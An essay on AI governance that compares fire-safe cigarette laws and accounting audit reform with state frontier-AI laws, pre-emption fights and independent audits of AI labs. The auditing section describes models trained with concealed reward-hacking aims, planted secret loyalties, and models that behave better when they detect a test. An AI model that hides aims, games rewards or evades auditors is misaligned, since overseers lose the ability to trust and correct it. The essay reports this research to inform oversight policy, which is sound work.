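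Legislators had first tried in the 1920s to require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, and they tried again in the 1970s. Joe Moakley, a Massachusetts congressman, took up the cause after a cigarette fire killed a family in his district in 1979. The Cigarette Safety Act of 1984 only set up a group to study whether such a cigarette was possible. The group, which included tobacco company representatives, concluded after three years that it was technically feasible. Bills to set a national standard then failed in the 1990s, including one that stalled after the 1994 midterm elections.

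The companies argued that smokers would dislike the new cigarettes, that the smoke might be more poisonous, and that a laboratory test could not predict what would happen on a real sofa. They also said people might become careless, and that fire-resistant furniture would be a better solution. The furniture argument had some merit, and federal rules did make mattresses safer. But a family may keep a sofa for 20 years, while a smoker finishes a pack in a day or two, so a change to cigarettes reaches homes much faster.

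Company documents weaken the claim about taste. *The Case for Fire Safe Cigarettes Made through Industry Documents* (Gunja, Wayne and colleagues, 2002) describes Project Hamlet, a Philip Morris programme from the 1980s to develop a fire-safe cigarette. The company's own tests suggested that smokers would accept it. Tobacco companies also gave money to fire safety organisations. *From Strange Bedfellows to Natural Allies* (Barbeau, Kelder and colleagues, 2005) describes how this support kept some of the most credible advocates of a fire-safe cigarette quiet for years.

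### New York's test

New York passed the first state fire-safe cigarette law in 2000, and its standard took effect on 28 June 2004. The tobacco industry was weaker there than in Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states could help stop a bill. New York grew almost no tobacco and had a large fire service.

To test a brand, a laboratory lights each of 40 cigarettes, lays it on filter paper and sees whether it burns to the end. The brand passes if no more than 10 do. A brand in which one cigarette in ten burns through will almost always pass, and one in which a third do will usually fail. The standard left manufacturers free to choose how to meet it, and anyone with the equipment could repeat the test.

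New York's rule also allowed a test that the industry could not dismiss as theoretical, because companies kept selling the old cigarettes in other states. *Effect of the New York State Cigarette Fire Safety Standard on Ignition Propensity, Smoke Constituents, and the Consumer Market* (Connolly, Alpert et al., 2005) compared the same brands across states and found that, on average, 10% of the New York cigarettes burned their full length, against 99.8% of those bought in California and Massachusetts. Sales in New York did not suffer. The warning about smoke was partly right, since the New York cigarettes gave off about 11% more carbon monoxide, but the paper found no sign that this made an already toxic product noticeably worse.

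### From one state to fifty

Philip Morris changed its position in stages. In 2000 it started selling its Merit brand in banded paper nationwide, and it came to support a single national standard. When Congress did not set one, the company accepted state laws as long as they followed New York's. It may have been sincere, but it also had less to lose than before. It already knew how to make the cigarette, and a universal rule would impose the same cost on competitors that were further behind.

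R.J. Reynolds took longer, announcing in October 2007 that it would convert all its brands by the end of 2009. The table uses the starting dates that Yau and Marshall list and counts the District of Columbia as a state.

| Year | States where the rule took effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 0 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 2 |
| 2007 | 3 | 5 |
| 2008 | 13 | 18 |
| 2009 | 15 | 33 |
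| 2010 | 15 | 48 |
| 2011 | 3 | 51 |

Three and a half years after New York's fire-safe cigarette rule took effect, only four other states had the rule in force. But one of them was California, and the five states together held about a fifth of the US population. Kentucky, a leading tobacco state, became the ninth in April 2008. By then Reynolds had already announced its switch to fire-safe cigarettes, so its lobbyists had little reason left to oppose the rule.

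Other states could move quickly because they copied New York's law. A coalition led by the National Fire Protection Association promoted a model bill based on it, with the same test and limit. This spared Iowa's legislators, for example, from devising their own standard and manufacturers from designing a separate cigarette for the state.

### How many lives the rule saved

Yau and Marshall examined 29,726 deaths in accidental home fires between 2000 and 2010. They compared each state's death rate before and after its law took effect, adjusting for age, sex, race and ethnicity. The rate was 19% lower afterwards, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 21%.

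The 19% reduction is surprisingly large. Smoking materials accounted for about 23% of home fire deaths in 2010, so if the laws caused the whole reduction, they must have prevented most deaths from smoking fires. The smoking share was probably higher before the laws, which makes the result a little easier to believe. But deaths among children under 15 fell by 48% before any adjustment, which is hard to attribute to fire-safe cigarettes alone.

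Yau and Marshall warn that death records do not show what started a fire, and that over the same period people smoked less, fewer families allowed smoking indoors, and more homes had smoke alarms and sprinklers. The adjustment also left out the calendar year, so any decline already under way would count as an effect of the laws. If home fire deaths had been falling by 3% a year for other reasons, the rate would have dropped about 14% in five years without any law. Most states adopted the rule in 2009 or later, which left little time to see its effect. In New York, which had the longest record, the rate fell by 16%. In 12 of the 44 states with enough deaths to compare, it fell by less than 5% or rose.

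*Effectiveness of the Cigarette Ignition Propensity Standard in Preventing Unintentional Residential Fires in Massachusetts* (Alpert, Christiani and colleagues, 2014) avoids some of these problems by comparing cigarette fires with fires that had other causes. Better smoke alarms should affect both. After the Massachusetts law, the odds that a cigarette had caused a given fire fell by 28%. The researchers found no clear fall among fires that hurt someone, though there were far fewer of those to study.

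If deaths fell in line with those fires, the rule would prevent 28% of smoking-fire deaths, or about 6% of all home fire deaths. Based on the 540 smoking-fire deaths in 2010, that is roughly 150 lives a year, about a third of what a 19% reduction would save. This lower figure is easier to defend, and it still makes the rule a bargain because the bands cost little and work without any effort from smokers.

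### The first state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the closest AI equivalents of New York's cigarette law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

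New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to changes that removed this ban, the bill's strictest clause, and brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York thus copied California, much as later states copied the first fire-safe cigarette law.

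Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so one would not expect incumbents to be weak there. The state nevertheless enacted more AI regulations than any other between 2016 and 2025, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It also has more power over the labs than a state they could stop serving. But starting there meant accepting a weaker law, since the governor vetoed the first bill and signed only a later one.

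When one state requires AI labs to publish information, people in every state can read it, even if no other state passes such a law. Texans, for example, can read a safety plan that a lab posts online for California. An interpretability audit required by one state would also benefit people elsewhere. Labs normally sell the same model everywhere, so any fault a lab repaired for the auditor would be repaired for customers in other states too.

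Starting with one state is a poor fit for watermarks, because OpenAI can mark text for users in the EU and leave it unmarked elsewhere at very little cost. Like the company that could keep its products apart for $1 million, it has no reason to convert the rest of its market until nearly every jurisdiction requires it to. The approach also suits location checks poorly, because the federal government controls exports and a state can do little about a chip on its way abroad.

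The states with AI laws most lack a result like the one from New York's burn test. A laboratory could tell within days whether the new cigarettes went out, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a published safety plan has prevented, and a year without one wouldn't prove that the plan worked. States could measure smaller things, such as how many incidents AI companies report late or how often outsiders catch a company breaking its own plan. Without such figures, a legislator in a third state has to take the value of SB 53 largely on trust.

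### Attempts to override the states

Companies that lose in the states can ask Congress for pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause that July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

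President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also restricts some federal money, including broadband grants, for states whose laws conflict with the policy, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order asked officials to draft a law for Congress to override state AI laws, though the law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the draft was to leave states free to act on child safety, data centres and their own use of AI.

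A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Six months after the threat, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected.

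The terms had still changed a lot in a year. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state authority for ten years and set no federal safety rules in exchange. The 2026 draft shortened this to three years and included regular audits. State laws had given their defenders something to trade for federal rules, but by September some defenders had stopped offering that trade. That month a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards that states would be free to exceed.

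### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Meanwhile, AI investors and executives had built a fund to influence congressional elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws, and it started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

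Its main opponent, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Voters who wanted stricter rules therefore had a rich ally, but one with a commercial interest in what those rules would be. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a few individuals to the industry's political groups. The Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, objects to both camps.

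Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, became the biggest target when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation.

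The spending may still have worked as a warning. A state legislator considering a similar bill now knows it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and election results don't show how many such bills legislators decided not to introduce. But a legislator would also have noticed that Bores's supporters outspent his attackers. Both camps have since begun trying to influence state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

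Leading the Future did badly in November. Its Republican arm and a group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and her opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". Another of its candidates lost in Montana. Most of its general election money went to safe seats, where it was unlikely to change the outcome. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses for the AI and cryptocurrency funds in the first 12 competitive races, though the figures don't separate the two industries. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

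Public First also had failures. In Florida, it spent $857,426 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with less than a third as much. The results also didn't show clearly what voters wanted on frontier safety. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres, and voters that night rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who voted against data centres because they worry about electricity bills may have no opinion on incident reports.

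Even so, the Democrats won control of Congress, and the light national rules that Leading the Future wanted seemed less likely than when the fund started. Barnett considers AI companies' influence a reversible obstacle to restraining AI, unlike the release of a dangerous model. The 2026 elections fit that view, but the fund still has just over $20 million, and its donors can afford to give much more.

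### Three federal bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

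Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act has a liability clause, and it would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal standards. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research.

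Letting states exceed a federal standard matters most when that standard is low. Under FRONTIER, a state could still write its own binding standards. The SAFE AI Act would leave states less to add, at least after its 18-month delay. Until then, companies would be regulated mainly by state laws like SB 53.

None of the three bills has passed, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who helped lead the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senate negotiators were recently working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws. A party that needs votes from the other side to pass its bill may accept such an override to keep the bill's audits.

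### Are fifty rules too many?

The industry's best argument for pre-emption is that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be expensive and favour the largest firms. Trump relied on this argument in his order, warning that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and although most failed, a small company still has to find out which ones passed.

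Suppose that complying with one state's law costs a company $200,000 a year. Complying with fifty different laws would then cost $10 million, a negligible amount for a leading lab but a fifth of revenue for a start-up that brings in $50 million. If the other 49 states instead copied the first law and each required only a filing that costs $5,000, the total would fall to $445,000, less than 1% of the start-up's revenue.

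Cigarettes followed the second pattern. Manufacturers had to certify their brands state by state, and many states charged fees for this, but companies could sell the same cigarette everywhere. Fear of a patchwork helped the rule spread, because it gave companies a reason to support New York's version over an unknown alternative. So far the frontier AI laws are following the same pattern, with New York's law moving closer to California's. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the argument about small firms has little force against them.

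The argument about compliance costs is stronger against state rules on hiring software, chatbots or medical advice, which can reach any company that uses AI. Those laws differ more, and they have no common test like the 40-cigarette test for fire safety. Congress could override the conflicting rules in these areas without touching SB 53. The cost to small employers is a good argument against such rules, but it is not a reason to cancel SB 53, which applies only to the largest labs.

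Copying another state's law also works less well when the technology changes quickly. The cigarette standard could stay the same for years because cigarettes did. If researchers find next year that AI developers should report a new kind of incident, 50 legislatures might take years to agree, and in the meantime their laws would differ. States could reduce this problem by letting an agency update the details, or by accepting a report that a company has already filed in another state. A competent federal regulator would probably handle these updates better than the states could.

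Many of the cigarette laws addressed possible conflict with national rules by providing that they would lapse if a federal standard for fire-safe cigarettes replaced them. Manufacturers could look forward to one national rule, but the state laws would stay in force until Congress wrote one. An AI law could include a similar clause, under which it would lapse only if the federal standard was at least as strict.

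## Getting independent auditors into AI companies

Independent laboratories could check a cigarette maker's claims by buying a packet in a shop and testing the smoke. Outside auditors can likewise buy access to an AI company's model and test it, but the training data, the model's internal activity and the staff who remember past failures are all inside the company. Their findings therefore depend mostly on what the company agrees to show them.

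### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can find out whether it helps criminals, gets facts wrong or treats groups of people differently. This works poorly if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and it comes late if the auditor tests only the finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

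| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Faults that appear under questioning | Faults that the model hides or rarely shows |
| Weights and activations | Knowledge or aims missing from the answers | Whether the model will act on them |
| Training data and records | What training rewarded, and likely causes of a fault | What the model actually learned |
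| Staff and documents | How the company monitors its models, what it knew and who decided | Anything the staff don't know or won't tell |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start at the lowest of the paper's four audit levels, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as well as the model.

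### The auditing game

In the best-known test of whether access matters, Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators gave a model a hidden aim and challenged other researchers to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The model's aim was to exploit mistakes made by reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training, even when users would dislike the result. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these mistakes, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the mistakes but held five back. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Finally, they trained it to conceal the aim when asked about it.

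Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden aim. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often label. It also helped to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to hide the aim only when writing as the assistant.

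The result is good evidence for giving auditors access to more than a model's answers, but weaker evidence for interpretability. All three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. A lab whose model developed a hidden aim by accident would probably have no such documents. There were also only four teams, so the fourth may have failed partly because of who was on it.

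Later studies used AI agents as auditors, which allows many more attempts. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an agent audit the same model. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the model. This agrees with the mixed results of *Pando*. An auditor who had to choose between training records and weights would therefore have reason to ask for the records first.

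### What interpretability cannot yet certify

No interpretability method can certify that a model has no hidden aim. An auditor can report finding one, or finding none after a certain kind of search. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit finds such aims 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. To lower it to 0.5%, the audit would have to find about nine in ten hidden aims.

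Nobody knows the true detection rate for a commercial model, because almost all the measured rates come from tests with aims that researchers planted. An auditor who finds a feature linked to deception also can't tell from that alone whether the model will deceive anyone. Auditors therefore can't provide an interpretability certificate for a law to require before release. A law could instead give auditors access and require them to publish what they searched for and how well their method finds planted faults, which they are able to do.

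### The companies' reasons for limiting access

Trade secrets are the reason companies give most openly for resisting independent audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This is a sound reason to keep certain facts from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share secrets with potential buyers and with the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting only some of the auditors see it, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

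Secrecy about safety also hurts other labs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Companies have a weaker excuse for hiding how they monitor their models than for hiding their training methods, because secrecy about training may protect their lead, protect the public from a faster race, or both.

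The security objection is that each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026. In March they stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that staff had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but counts both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send model weights to an auditor's own computers, but it is a much weaker objection when auditors work in the lab's building on the lab's machines.

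Companies rarely mention liability, though they have reason to fear what an audit would put on record. That record would benefit the public. A fairer objection is that an auditor may misunderstand an employee's remark and publish the misunderstanding as fact. Letting the company correct errors before publication would address this.

Delay is a serious objection to an audit that must finish before a release. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a lab may launch a new model every few months. But the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes between models would leave room for an audit of that length. Auditors already inside the company can also work while training continues. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoided the problem by assessing whole companies periodically, regardless of release dates.

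No company says it restricts auditors to avoid embarrassment, so that motive has to be inferred from what it lets them publish. Anthropic has a fairly good record. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR more access. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Such a clause is useful, but a company can still remove the evidence behind an unfavourable finding by calling it confidential.

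### How audits dropped out of the state bills

Three American state bills on frontier AI once included compulsory audits, but none of those requirements became law. California's SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted report, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes, mainly to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred, and got many of them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and his veto message focused on a different objection, that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them.

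The 2025 successor, SB 53, contained a weaker requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed it in September, shortly before passing the bill. Under the final law, large developers must explain how they use outside assessors and report the extent to which those assessors helped examine each new frontier model. A company that used no outside assessors can comply by reporting that.

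An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. The final law instead set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

Business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, and AI companies and investors lobbied over RAISE. They were trying to block or weaken the bills. It is harder to show that their lobbying led to the removal of the audit clauses in particular. Legislators may also have cut these clauses because few organisations could do the audits, or because a governor had just vetoed a bill that contained an audit clause.

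Under federal pressure, several labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House set an end-of-year deadline for hiring them. A pledge like this leaves each company to negotiate the terms with its own auditor.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had been giving outside evaluators more access for a year. For a review in October 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 it could also try participating companies' most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, the text they produce while working towards an answer. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, with access like an employee's.

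METR was the first to get this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that something was redacted and whether it mattered to a finding. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

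Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent. Accenture will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, and Accenture is also the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it admitted that pooled or government money would be better but said that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

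Accenture's yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fee to survive. But its consultants sell projects built on Claude, and a damning report could make those projects harder to sell.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ.

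The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no fee and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

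Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI's protocol also includes disclosure periods, during which assessors may have to withhold their findings.

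METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, is the only outside group whose main job is to analyse a model's internals. Its work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

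Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because no law forced OpenAI to sign them, but he concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI, however, calls them a first phase. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, and whether it arrives will show if OpenAI was sincere.

### The report with most of its best evidence missing

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice a dangerous model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

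Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

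*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a better reason than most, because a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to the rivals whose haste worries safety advocates. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell which motive is behind it.

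METR's access still produced useful results. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It called a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

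Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's review was therefore not an interpretability audit, and it shows how much an auditor can learn from documents and staff alone.

### A bargain the companies can still leave

The companies have not blocked the auditors, and METR says its access exceeded its expectations. But the resistance has not ended, because the companies keep control over what could hurt them most. They choose the auditor, decide what it may see and remove facts from its report. The terms described above also give no assessor the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

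The arrangement between AI labs and independent auditors looks most like a bargain. The labs get a credible outsider who can confirm their good conduct, and perhaps a better chance of shaping future rules. The auditors get information they could not otherwise obtain and the right to complain publicly about what is missing. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of political losers suggested that a lab would negotiate over audits but resist giving the auditor a veto, and so far that has been right.

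A voluntary arrangement holds only as long as both sides want to continue it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A lab that received a very damaging draft could redact much of it, end the pilot and invite a friendlier firm next time. Amodei has asked for a law requiring outside evaluators, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but the details of that law will matter more than the request, as the accounting industry found.

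### Auditors who also sold consulting

American companies have long paid the accountants who audit them. By 1999, consulting and similar services brought in about half of the five largest accounting firms' American revenue, so an auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose much more than the audit fee. In June 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed barring auditors from selling many of these services to companies they audited.

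Arthur Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG fought the proposal. Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers were willing to accept limits. Ernst & Young had just sold its consulting business, so it had much less to lose. Members of Congress warned that the SEC might lose funding, and Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to oppose the rule. In November the SEC settled for a compromise that mainly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work.

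The firms had a reasonable argument that consulting helped auditors understand a client and that nobody had shown it made audits worse. That summer, a panel on audit quality reported finding no audit harmed by consulting work. In about a quarter of the cases it examined where the auditor had sold both services, it found that the consulting had helped. But the panel came from a body connected with the profession, and it could have missed some harm because auditors rarely record why they decide not to press a question.

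Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In June 2002 another Andersen client, WorldCom, revealed an even larger fraud. Within weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, with a Senate vote of 99 to 0.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, must hire the auditor and set its fee, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits,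 so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower, but few of these failures would have come to light without inspections.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail, and Enron does not prove that such fees corrupt auditors. The audit fee alone may be enough to make an auditor reluctant to challenge a client, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying that fee.

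The act was also expensive. The SEC had expected its rules on internal financial controls to cost an average company $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. A survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including that fee. Legislators writing an AI audit law in the weeks after a disaster could easily underestimate its cost too, which is a good reason to learn from small trials now.

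### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy.

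Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system itself improved reporting, beyond any effect of choosing honest people.

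The plants' average emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had more reason to clean up once the regulator could see their true readings. Gujarat made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A calculation suggests why the changes work better together. Suppose an AI auditor expects to earn $15 million in profit from a lab over five years, and an unfavourable report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. Reporting a problem honestly then costs it an expected $6 million. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and notices half of the false ones, a dishonest auditor gets caught 10% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make honesty more profitable. If the lab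 has no influence over who gets the next contract, honesty costs the auditor nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit to check against and an instrument for measuring particles. AI auditors have no equivalent. Good incentives make auditors report what they find, but AI auditors still need a method for checking safety claims. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do.

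### Who picks, who pays, who redacts and who rechecks

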